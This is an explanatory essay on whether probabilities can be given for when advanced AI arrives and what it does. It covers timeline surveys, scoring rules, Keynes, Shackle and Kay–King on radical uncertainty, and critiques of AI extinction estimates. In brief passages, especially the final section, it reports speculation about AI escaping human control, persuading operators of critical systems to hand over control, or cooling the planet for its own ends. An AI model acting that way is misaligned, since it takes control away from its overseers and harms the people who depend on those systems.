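# Can probabilities be given for the arrival and effects of advanced AI?

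## What is being forecast, and what a probability can mean

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, how it will affect economies and societies, and how likely it is to end in disaster. Researchers, company heads, survey panels and bloggers all publish such forecasts, mostly as a year or a percentage. No one has seen advanced AI arrive before, so no one can count how often it came quickly or ended badly. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that people should not put probabilities on questions of this sort. Many forecasters answer that a rough number is better than a vague word. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what is being forecast and what a probability is.

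### The dates on offer

Two forecasts from the spring of 2026 lie twenty-two years apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a standing panel that the institute surveys every month, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put his median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. (A forecaster's median is the year by which he thinks the event as likely as not to have happened.)

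The two groups were forecasting different things. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. For the institute's panel, AGI is a system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If an automated coder arrived in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050, both forecasts would be right.

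The experts' median year of 2050 is also a conditional forecast. The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the year by which the chance reaches 50% moves to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the product of a panel's median answers need not equal its median answer to the combined question. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

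Kokotajlo's forecast is already out of date. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues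 call for a pause in the same post, so they hope this assumption proves false.

Other forecasters now give dates in between, or dispute the earliest ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives 2038 as his own median for transformative AI. He cites a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter pieces of real work than the early forecasts imply.

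A survey by AI Impacts, a project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, shows how much the wording of a question matters. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the even-odds year was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap. The respondents probably did not have a settled date in mind. Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

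A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this criticism of the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The question includes a robotics requirement, which could push the date back until long after AI can do remote jobs. But a system could also meet the whole definition and still be unable to complete a long project.

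An AI timeline is best given as a spread of probability over years, because a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord describes a distribution that Kokotajlo published for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred years away. People who hear "2030" from Kokotajlo and "2038" from Ord think the two disagree, but both place most of their probability over the same decades.

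### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people mix up in ordinary speech. Risk, in his sense, has odds that someone knows or can work out. A motor insurer can't tell whether a given customer will crash this year, but it can price the policy using records of millions of drivers. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds or can work them out. A seventeen-year-old choosing a trade, for example, has no records from which to calculate the odds that anyone will still pay for it in forty years.

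John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937, in a passage that Kay quotes. Keynes regarded the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention as uncertain. He did not regard roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly so. Kay says people can arrive at usable odds either by reasoning from a mechanism they understand, as with a pack of cards, or by counting a long run of past cases, as with road accidents. Where neither is possible, he and King speak of radical uncertainty.

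### Two readings of probability

Whether a forecaster can give a probability for something outside Knight's "risk" depends on what a probability means. On the frequency reading, it is the share of cases in which an event happens over a long run of similar cases. A one in six chance of rolling a six means that about a sixth of the rolls in a long run come up six. On this reading, "a 40% chance of AGI by 2050" is meaningless, because 2050 will come only once, not in a long run of similar cases.

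On the other reading, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this idea, called subjective probability, between the wars. The standard way to measure it is with bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 70p, your probability of rain is 0.7.

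Ramsey's argument for treating beliefs this way was that anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone would pay 60p for a ticket on "AGI by 2040" and 60p for a ticket on "no AGI by 2040", and the winning ticket pays £1. He would spend £1.20 on the pair and get back exactly £1. Avoiding a Dutch book shows only that a person's probabilities are consistent, not that they are accurate. Someone who would pay 1p for the first ticket and 99p for the second avoids one, and so does someone who would pay 99p and 1p.

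Kay calls it meaningless to say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania with probability 0.7, since it either is the capital or it is not (the capital is Harrisburg). That seems right if the probability is meant as a frequency. But 0.7 can also describe how strongly someone who half remembers his geography believes the claim, and it is reasonable for him to report that.

The AI probabilities in circulation are degrees of belief, even when a computer model produces them. For its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project ran a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. These percentages look like frequencies because they are shares of simulated histories, but the forecasters chose the simulations' starting settings by judgement. One of them, Brendan Halstead, then decided that the results felt too confident and gave 60% and 80%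 instead. He offered reasons, such as limits that the model might leave out, but he didn't derive the reduction of about ten points from a count of past cases, so any trust in his numbers needs another basis.

### Checking a stated belief

One way to judge a probability is by the forecaster's record, and the terms for doing this come from fields with many past cases, such as weather forecasting. Suppose a couple wants to marry outdoors on 14 June and asks how likely rain is. Their *reference class* is the set of past cases they treat as similar to the wedding day, such as every June day in that town for thirty years. The *base rate* is how often the event happened within that class. If it rained on 270 of those 900 days, the base rate is 30%. The couple could instead have used only the June days that followed a dry week and got 20%, and they can't tell from the records which class is right.

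Either figure applies to next June only if rain in the town is a *stationary process*, one whose causes and odds stay the same over time, as they do for draws from a well-shuffled pack of cards. Rain in a warming climate is not quite stationary, so the oldest Junes on record are slightly worse evidence than the recent ones. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many days a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of them.

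Calibration alone is cheap. A forecaster who says 30% every single June day will be well calibrated and no help at all in choosing a date. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is in, also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are then

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

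$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -\left[\,o \ln p + (1 - o)\ln(1 - p)\,\right]$$

and one averages them over many forecasts. Lower is better for both, as written here. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic.

Suppose Anna gives rain an 80% chance and Ben gives it 60%. If it rains, Anna's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben's is 0.16, and their logarithmic scores are 0.22 and 0.51. Lower is better on both. If it stays dry, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.36, and their logarithmic scores are 1.61 and 0.92. Suppose they repeat these forecasts on ten days and it rains on eight of them. Anna's Brier score then averages 0.16 and Ben's 0.20, and their logarithmic scores average 0.50 and 0.59. Anna is the better forecaster, but someone who compared their scores on only one of the two dry days would have picked Ben.

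Under both rules, Anna can expect the best score by stating her real belief. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The rules differ in how they penalize false certainty. If she says an event is impossible and it happens, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while her logarithmic score is infinite.

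AGI, on any one definition, arrives only once, so the 2050 and 2027 forecasts can each be checked against only one outcome. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel some that resolve within months, such as how long a software task AI will complete by the end of the year. Skill at those questions may or may not carry over to forecasting a date decades away.

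### Three kinds of AI forecast

People use "timelines" to mean forecasts of different things. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen, including a system with a given ability, an effect on the physical world, a point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everybody's death. In a comment that he reproduces, Lifland gives a new median for the superhuman AI researcher and, within a few lines, worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The worry may be justified, but it is a different kind of forecast and needs its own argument. Three kinds of forecast are worth distinguishing.

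Capability dates are forecasts of when a system will be able to do something, and they include the dates for the automated coder and the panel's AGI. These forecasts have the most measurement behind them, but their weakness is an unclear threshold. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for it from the valley, but as they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered it. He notes that *Nature* ran a piece in February 2026 arguing that existing systems already count as AGI. The institute lets a majority of its panel decide what counts, which makes the question answerable but also makes it partly a forecast of what experts will say.

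Forecasts of economic and social effects depend not only on capability but also on what firms adopt, what it costs them and what the law allows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for anything smaller. The 24% and 11% add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but the experts' answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. The rest suggests either that the experts expect enormous effects without AGI, or that they did not check one answer against the other. Ord defines transformative AI by both its capability (it could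 take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours) and its effects (it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress).

Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Such an estimate is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who puts these chances at 20% and 50% arrives at 10%, as does someone who puts them at 100% and 10%, so two people can give the same survey answer while disagreeing widely about both.

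Scoring gives little help with this last kind. Suppose one person puts the probability of human extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If extinction happens, no one will be alive to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.01 and 0.0001, a tiny difference based on a single outcome that both people thought likely.

Forecasters of AI capabilities can use existing measurements, while those who forecast economic effects have to guess how people will use the technology. Forecasters of catastrophe have no past cases to count and may never learn whether they were right. An argument against giving a probability for one of these forecasts may not apply to the others, so whether a probability can be given has to be considered separately for each.

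## The argument that unknowable futures should not be given probabilities

The argument against putting numbers on questions like these is much older than the debate about AI. Keynes made it in 1921 and again in 1937. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle kept making it after the war, when most economists had lost interest, and Kay and King revived it in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They all thought that people often know something about the future, but too little to turn into a number, and that making one up does not help. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk from late 2025, King adds that a made-up number can do harm. He thinks an attempt to quantify the risk of a pandemic would have got in the way of preparing for one.

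### Keynes and probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes treated a probability as a relation between a claim and the evidence for it. He argued that this relation has a number in cases such as dice, but often has none. If two walkers are caught in a thunderstorm, their chance of getting home alive falls, but they can't say by how much without statistics on lightning. Sometimes people can't even rank the possibilities. A walker who sees that the barometer is high but the clouds are black need not think rain more likely than no rain, less likely, or equally likely. Keynes thought the walker might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

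Keynes took another example from a court case. A newspaper ran a beauty contest with 6,000 entrants, and one man was to pick twelve winners from the last fifty. One of the fifty did not get a proper chance to attend the selection, and sued. A judge estimated that she had lost about a one in four chance of winning, since there were twelve prizes for fifty women. But she had come first in her district, which some of the others had not, and the result depended on one man's taste. The judge got his number by leaving this evidence out. Someone who estimates the odds of AGI by counting earlier inventions also gets a number by ignoring whatever is peculiar to AI.

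Ramsey (1922) compared Keynes to a surveyor who can't see whether a mountain hidden in mist is taller than the others, and so gives it a "non-numerical height". The comparison assumes that a numerical probability exists but is hidden, which Keynes had already denied. He held that a probability depends on the evidence a person has, so new evidence produces a new probability rather than uncovering the old one. Ramsey's later account, in which bets reveal degrees of belief, shifts the question to whether a person holds a definite belief at all. King replies that most people do not bet on most things. The respondents to the AI Impacts survey probably did not hold definite beliefs about timing, since their dates for tasks and occupations lay so far apart.

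Keynes did accept that a person can place a hard case between two others whose odds he knows. For example, someone might think AGI by 2040 is more likely than rolling a six on a die but less likely than not rolling one. Keynes warned only against concluding that the hard case must therefore have an exact probability somewhere between the two.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, argued that people who "simply do not know" but have to act anyway assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants. They also take current prices and opinions to be a correct summary of what is coming, and they copy other people. He expected judgements with so little basis to hold steady for a while and then shift violently. AI timelines also shift suddenly. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs largely because of one report, but that report contained new measurements,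 which ought to change a forecast. Keynes's diagnosis would fit better if forecasters had changed their timelines only because others had.

### Shackle and the outcomes nobody has listed

In *Great Thinkers*, a British Academy feature on Shackle, Kay and King credit the Liverpool professor with keeping Keynes's view alive while the economics profession moved away from it. Kay says that twenty years earlier, people would have called him and King heretics for agreeing with Shackle.

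His main argument concerns lists, and Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains it for risk analysts. The probabilities of a full set of outcomes must add up to 1. Write θ₁ to θₘ for the outcomes that a forecaster has thought of, and ε for everything else:

$$p(\theta_1) + p(\theta_2) + \dots + p(\theta_m) + p(\varepsilon) = 1$$

Most probability models assume that ε is negligible. Shackle thought it was large in most important decisions, and that nobody could say how large because nobody knows which outcomes it covers.

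Suppose a ministry lists three ways in which AI might change the labour market. It gives them 50%, 30% and 10%, and keeps 10% for anything else. A year later its staff think of two more, and each seems to deserve 15%. To make room, they have to use up the 10% they kept and take 20 points from the original three, though they have learned nothing new about those three. That leaves nothing for any other possibility. People also tend to make the leftover share too small. For example, when people are asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow, they give a lower figure than the sum of their separate answers for oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way.

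Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, does not solve the problem, because an outcome that starts with zero probability stays there. Derbyshire borrows an example in which a woman estimates the share of red balls in an urn that she believes holds only red and black ones, then draws a yellow ball. No update can take her from her old beliefs to sensible new ones, so she has to make a new list of possible outcomes and start again.

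Shackle also thought that people's decisions create new outcomes. He called a decision a "crucial experiment" if it destroys the circumstances in which it was made, so that nobody can repeat it. A company makes such a decision when it publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers needed to run it). It can't take the weights back or list beforehand what strangers will build with them.

Shackle proposed replacing probability with a measure of how surprised a person would be by each outcome, say from 0 for "perfectly possible" to 10 for "impossible". These scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a newly imagined outcome can be scored without changing the others. The decision-maker then looks at the most striking gain and the most striking loss. Derbyshire imagines an entrepreneur with $5,000 to invest, who focuses on a possible loss of $10,000 with a surprise of about 3 and a possible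 gain of $25,000 with a surprise of about 4. A weakness of the method is that two outcomes can get the same score even when one is much more likely. With a die, rolling a six and not rolling a six are both perfectly possible, so both score 0, although not rolling a six is five times as likely.

Derbyshire concedes that someone can give a single event a subjective probability without listing the alternatives, but he objects that this still fixes attention on what people already know. That may be a good reason to use other methods as well, but it does not show that the probability is illegitimate. The question "Will any company have an automated coder by the end of 2030?" has only two possible answers, yes and no, even if a war over chip factories or a new way of training models would make the answer harder to guess. Shackle's argument does apply in full to a question like "What will AI do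 to family life?", because no list of its possible answers could be complete.

### What Kay and King say about AI

Kay and King have said little about AI directly. In their Prospect article *The radical uncertainties of coronavirus* (2020), they discussed the astronomer Martin Rees's list of threats to human survival, which included runaway climate change, pandemics and "robots escaping our control". They wrote that people have imagined all of these threats, but that they remain radically uncertain. In his 2025 talk, King called AI a good example of a technology that people can imagine in general terms but whose path they cannot predict.

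These remarks separate AI from the pair's best-known example, the wheel. The two argue that nobody could discuss the probability of the wheel's invention beforehand, because anyone who could describe it well enough to ask had already invented it. Nobody a century ago could have called the smartphone improbable, because nobody had the idea at all. But King says that much innovation consists of finding a way to do something people have already imagined, such as travelling into space, and his description of AI puts it in this group. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Radical Uncertainty*, a review of the book, likewise places the book's subject in the wide range between unlikely events with known odds and events that nobody can imagine.

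Even the wheel is a weaker example than it seems. Before it existed, nobody could have asked about an axle, but someone hauling stones could have asked whether people would ever move the same stone with half as many men. Forecasts of AI capability are like the question about the stone, because they specify what a system will do and leave open how it will work. The wheel argument therefore does not rule out a probability for the automated coder, though it does rule out probabilities for particular things that people may later invent with AI's help, since nobody can name them yet.

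A forecast can still fail because the forecaster doesn't know how machines will come to do a task. In a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2026) describes how economists misjudged which tasks machines could take over. They believed that a machine would have to reason as people do to outperform them. Machines now drive cars, make medical diagnoses and identify birds from photographs without reasoning that way, and many of the tasks that economists had thought safe for displaced workers were not. A forecaster can avoid this mistake when predicting capabilities by allowing for more than one method. It is harder to avoid when predicting effects on jobs, because the order in which machines learn different tasks determines who loses work first.

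### Changing odds

Kay and King accept probabilities for stationary processes, whose causes stay the same or change only slowly, such as short-term weather, motor accidents and ordinary death rates. They deny that politics, business and finance are stationary, because people change how they behave. King says the same about the rise and fall of technologies.

AI development is not stationary. METR found that its pace at Anthropic changed within a year, and the money, staff and methods behind it keep changing too. So a forecaster can't estimate the odds of the next breakthrough from the rate of past ones, the way an insurer can with car crashes.

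Changing causes are a bigger problem for forecasts that look further ahead. Kay and King accept life tables even though death rates drift, so some change is compatible with using probabilities. Someone forecasting next spring's models needs the causes to hold roughly steady for six months, while someone forecasting 2050 needs to know how they will change over decades. Social effects are harder to forecast at any distance because they also depend on laws and habits that AI may itself change.

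King says in passing that some progress comes in leaps and some from a large number of small improvements. If AI advances through thousands of small improvements, luck in any one of them hardly matters, and overall progress may be fairly regular. The argument against giving probabilities is much stronger if the next stage needs a leap that nobody has yet made, because past improvements are little guide to when someone will make it.

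### Models and small worlds

A small world is a model with a complete list of outcomes. Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, credits the distinction between small and large worlds to Jimmie Savage, the statistician whose work did much to make subjective probability standard in economics. Kay and King object to people applying a number from the small world directly to the large one.

Their favourite example comes from David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who told the *Financial Times* in August 2007 that the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures how far prices typically move from their average. If daily moves followed the bell curve, a move that large in a given direction would happen about once in 10¹³⁷ days, and the universe is only about 5 × 10¹² days old. The explanation was an error in the bank's model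 rather than bad luck.

The AI Futures Project's simulations of when an automated coder will arrive are also a small world. Kay objects to running a model repeatedly on guessed inputs because different guesses at the same thing don't add up to a probability distribution, though he accepts that the runs can show the range of outcomes and which inputs matter most. Halstead seems to have shared some of this worry, since he cut the model's 70% probability for January 2030 to 60%. Kay and King could fairly object that he didn't know whether to subtract ten points or forty. But his 60% is a judgement informed by a model, and their objection would defeat it only if he had presented it as a measurement.

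Kay and King go too far when they dismiss individual calculations, such as Nate Silver's estimate of the probability of the September 11 attacks, which their book calls meaningless. The blogger datascienceconfidential replies in *Reading ‘Radical Uncertainty’* that every probability is relative to some model, so a critic may call the model bad, but the calculation within it still has a meaning. The reviewer adds that the book's contrast between known odds and unlisted outcomes leaves out cases like the World Cup, where a bookmaker knows every possible result but still has to estimate the odds. A yes-or-no question about AI also has known possible answers and odds that must be estimated, but the bookmaker has thousands of past matches to learn from.

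Kay's other leading example of misused probability is Barack Obama's decision to order the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Cassam (2021), reviewing the book in *John Kay and Mervyn King*, refers readers to David Omand's *How Spies Think* for a more sympathetic account of Bayesian reasoning in intelligence work.

### Beliefs that change the outcome

Kay and King argue that in most social questions, what people believe affects what happens. Astronomers' beliefs have no effect on the orbit of Venus, but people who believe that a virus is dangerous stay at home, which changes the course of the epidemic. Derbyshire traces this difficulty for forecasters to Knight, who said that they have to work out how other people will respond as well as what is happening. Financial regulators face the same problem because banks look for ways round each new rule as soon as it appears.

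Beliefs about the future of AI can change that future in several ways. Companies can build bigger models because investors expect them to pay off. V2 Radio's *Artificial intelligence could cause global economic downturn, Bank of England governor warns* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor, warned G20 finance ministers in a letter that a fall in the value of AI companies could have global effects. Such a fall would probably also delay the next models, so early arrival dates could turn out wrong because investors stopped believing in them. A forecast can also fail because people believe it, as would happen if governments believed Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 and imposed the pause they call for.

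This argument applies to capability dates as well as to social effects, and perhaps most of all to catastrophe, which people will try to prevent if they expect it. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by making a conditional forecast, as Lifland and colleagues do by assuming no big deliberate slowdown. But anyone who wants to know what will happen also needs the probability that this assumption holds, which depends on what people come to believe. The problem is smaller for forecasts a few months ahead, because companies have already raised much of the money and begun much of the work.

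### Puzzles and mysteries

Kay and King accept that superforecasters are good at *puzzles*, which have a clear definition and a correct answer, but say that this is the wrong skill. One such puzzle was whether Britain would confirm more than 100,000 coronavirus cases by 15 May 2020. People wanted to know how serious the outbreak would be and what it would do to the economy. Kay and King call these questions *mysteries*, because the answers may be unclear even afterwards.

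How long a software task AI will be able to complete by December is a puzzle, because the question has a definite answer, while whether AI will have been good for humanity by 2100 is a mystery that a panel might still be arguing about in 2150. The arrival of AGI is harder to classify. The Forecasting Research Institute turned it into a puzzle by using a panel vote to decide the answer, and Metaculus did so with a list of tests. Both questions will have answers, but a reader who wants to know when to retrain or what to regulate may need the answer to a different question.

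Still, people can break parts of a mystery into puzzles. Part of the question "What will AI do to work?" is whether unemployment will exceed 10% in 2035, and a government would learn a lot from good answers to twenty such questions. Kay and King could reply that choosing the questions is the hard part, and that skill at answering them doesn't help with choosing them. They would be right, but that is a reason to choose the questions carefully, and a government would still want the answers.

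In the Prospect article, Kay and King also say that nobody can sensibly state how probable it was that the virus would emerge in Wuhan in a particular month. Few AI forecasters ask anything so specific. In the same article, Kay and King call a global pandemic likely at some point but not very likely to arrive in 2020. These are forecasts, even though Kay insists that likelihood and probability are different things and Keynes also let people rank outcomes without giving them numbers. The remaining dispute is about how precisely to state such forecasts, and the Wuhan example does not settle that for questions about AI's capabilities or effects.

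### What they would do instead

Kay and King want people to begin by asking "what is going on here?", by which they mean finding the explanation that best fits the facts, before calculating anything. A decision-maker then forms a *reference narrative*, a realistic account of how they expect things to go, such as a business strategy or a family's financial plan. A risk is anything that might derail this narrative. A good plan survives surprises, and Kay borrows two ways of achieving this from engineering: building a system so that one part can fail without bringing down the rest, and keeping spare capacity. The plan only has to be good enough, because without probabilities nobody can say which plan is best.

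Kay and King still value models as aids to thought. They admire a simple model of the spread of AIDS by Robert May and Roy Anderson, who saw that the number of a person's sexual partners mattered more than the number of encounters. It proved a better guide than an elaborate World Health Organization model that did not account for this. The equivalent for AI would be to focus on the one or two things that progress most depends on and worry less about simulating everything else.

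People do seem to make decisions through stories. *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* uses interviews with 52 asset managers in 2007 and 2011 to describe how professionals act when they can't list the outcomes. Such interviews are evidence of how fund managers decide, but they don't show that the managers would have done worse using probabilities.

Datascienceconfidential objects that choosing a reference narrative means picking the outcome that seems most likely and treating it as certain, so the method needs a judgement of likelihood to get started. The reviewer tests the method in a toy world where three outcomes have true probabilities of 1/30, 2/30 and 27/30. Only the first two have ever happened, and forecasters also consider a fourth outcome that never will. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in the forecast probabilities,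 so higher is better. A forecaster who relies on past frequencies scores −0.26. One who puts all the weight on the likelier of the two familiar outcomes scores −0.68. One who puts half the weight on that outcome and half on the fourth, as a hedge against the unknown, scores −0.25, slightly better than the forecaster who relies on past frequencies.

The reviewer calls the example contrived, and it supports only half of Kay and King's advice. If the first forecaster also moved half his weight to the fourth outcome and split the rest by past frequencies, he would score −0.15 and beat everyone. The advantage came from leaving room for surprise, which a forecaster can do while still using probabilities.

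No one can plan for every surprise. A government whose reference narrative is that AI will stay a useful tool can think of many ways for that to go wrong, including mass unemployment, a market crash and the loss of control that Rees warned about. It must also prepare for floods and pandemics. Spare capacity helps with several of these at once, but the budget can't cover them all. By ranking the threats, which Keynes would allow, the government can decide where to start, but not whether the first threat deserves twice as much money as the second or fifty times as much. It needs some idea of how much more likely one is than the other to decide that, even if it can only give a range.

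## The argument that AI extinction probabilities should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower objection than Kay and King. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments acting on forecasts of human extinction, because the forecasters can't give the public a reason to believe them. They accept that a single event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies making these forecasts.

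Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They hold, as a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A bookmaker doesn't have to explain his odds on the Kentucky Derby, since anyone who dislikes them can decline to bet, but people can't opt out of a law in the same way. If a government stops companies from publishing the weights of their AI models, it also restricts the people who would have used those models.

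The exact probability matters because extinction would kill so many people. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government that based its policy on expected deaths might halt AI development at 1% and settle for a research programme at 0.01%. If the count also includes everyone who might ever be born, the loss is so large that even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal hell outweighs anything they would give up by believing.

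### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: counting past cases, working from a theory, and appealing to the forecaster's own judgement. Kay also accepts the first two.

Motor insurers estimate risk by counting past cases, and they can tolerate an estimate that shifts by 20% when they choose a different set of records. For AI extinction, people have proposed counting animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. They grant that AI extinction differs from motor insurance only in degree, and that forecasters have found useful comparisons even for a country leaving the eurozone,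 but they think AI extinction is much less like anything in the past.

For one threat to human survival, the impact of a large asteroid, theory can give a probability that a sceptic can check. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts bigger than any they have seen. They can combine this with a calculation, based on physics and data from nuclear weapons tests, of how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin the world's harvests.

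A long run of data isn't enough to make an extinction estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a curve that researchers fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But that point is about ten million times beyond the data, and a slight bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The curve's slope also changed a great deal within those fifty years. Past data is a better guide to asteroid impacts, which follow the same physics from one century to the next, than to terrorism, where attackers change their methods and governments respond.

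Even the asteroid calculation leaves out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, and titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether those efforts would succeed. A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay sees this omission as an advantage, because a government deciding whether to pay for deflection wants to know the risk if it does nothing. AI has no comparable risk from doing nothing, because it exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

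A single unconditional probability of extinction from AI mixes the danger with the forecaster's guess about how hard people will try to avert it. Probabilities still have some use, because a forecaster can estimate the risk if current laws and safety work continue.

For AI, some researchers have tried to build a theory by estimating how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids, and an estimate of computing power doesn't show whether people would keep control. The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. They don't regard this as a separate source of evidence, because intuition must still come from past cases or some theory, and appealing to it only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it.

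### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. Superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats gave estimates, argued about them, and could earn money by persuading one another.

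The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave figures too small to see on the tournament's graph. An AI expert at the upper quartile therefore gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants today might answer differently.

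Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither group had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that they would soon be proved wrong.

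The estimates may partly reflect people's general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and summarised the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study's finding that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

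Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons the tournament's participants wrote down. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. The two see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the participants' hunches more credible than anyone else's.

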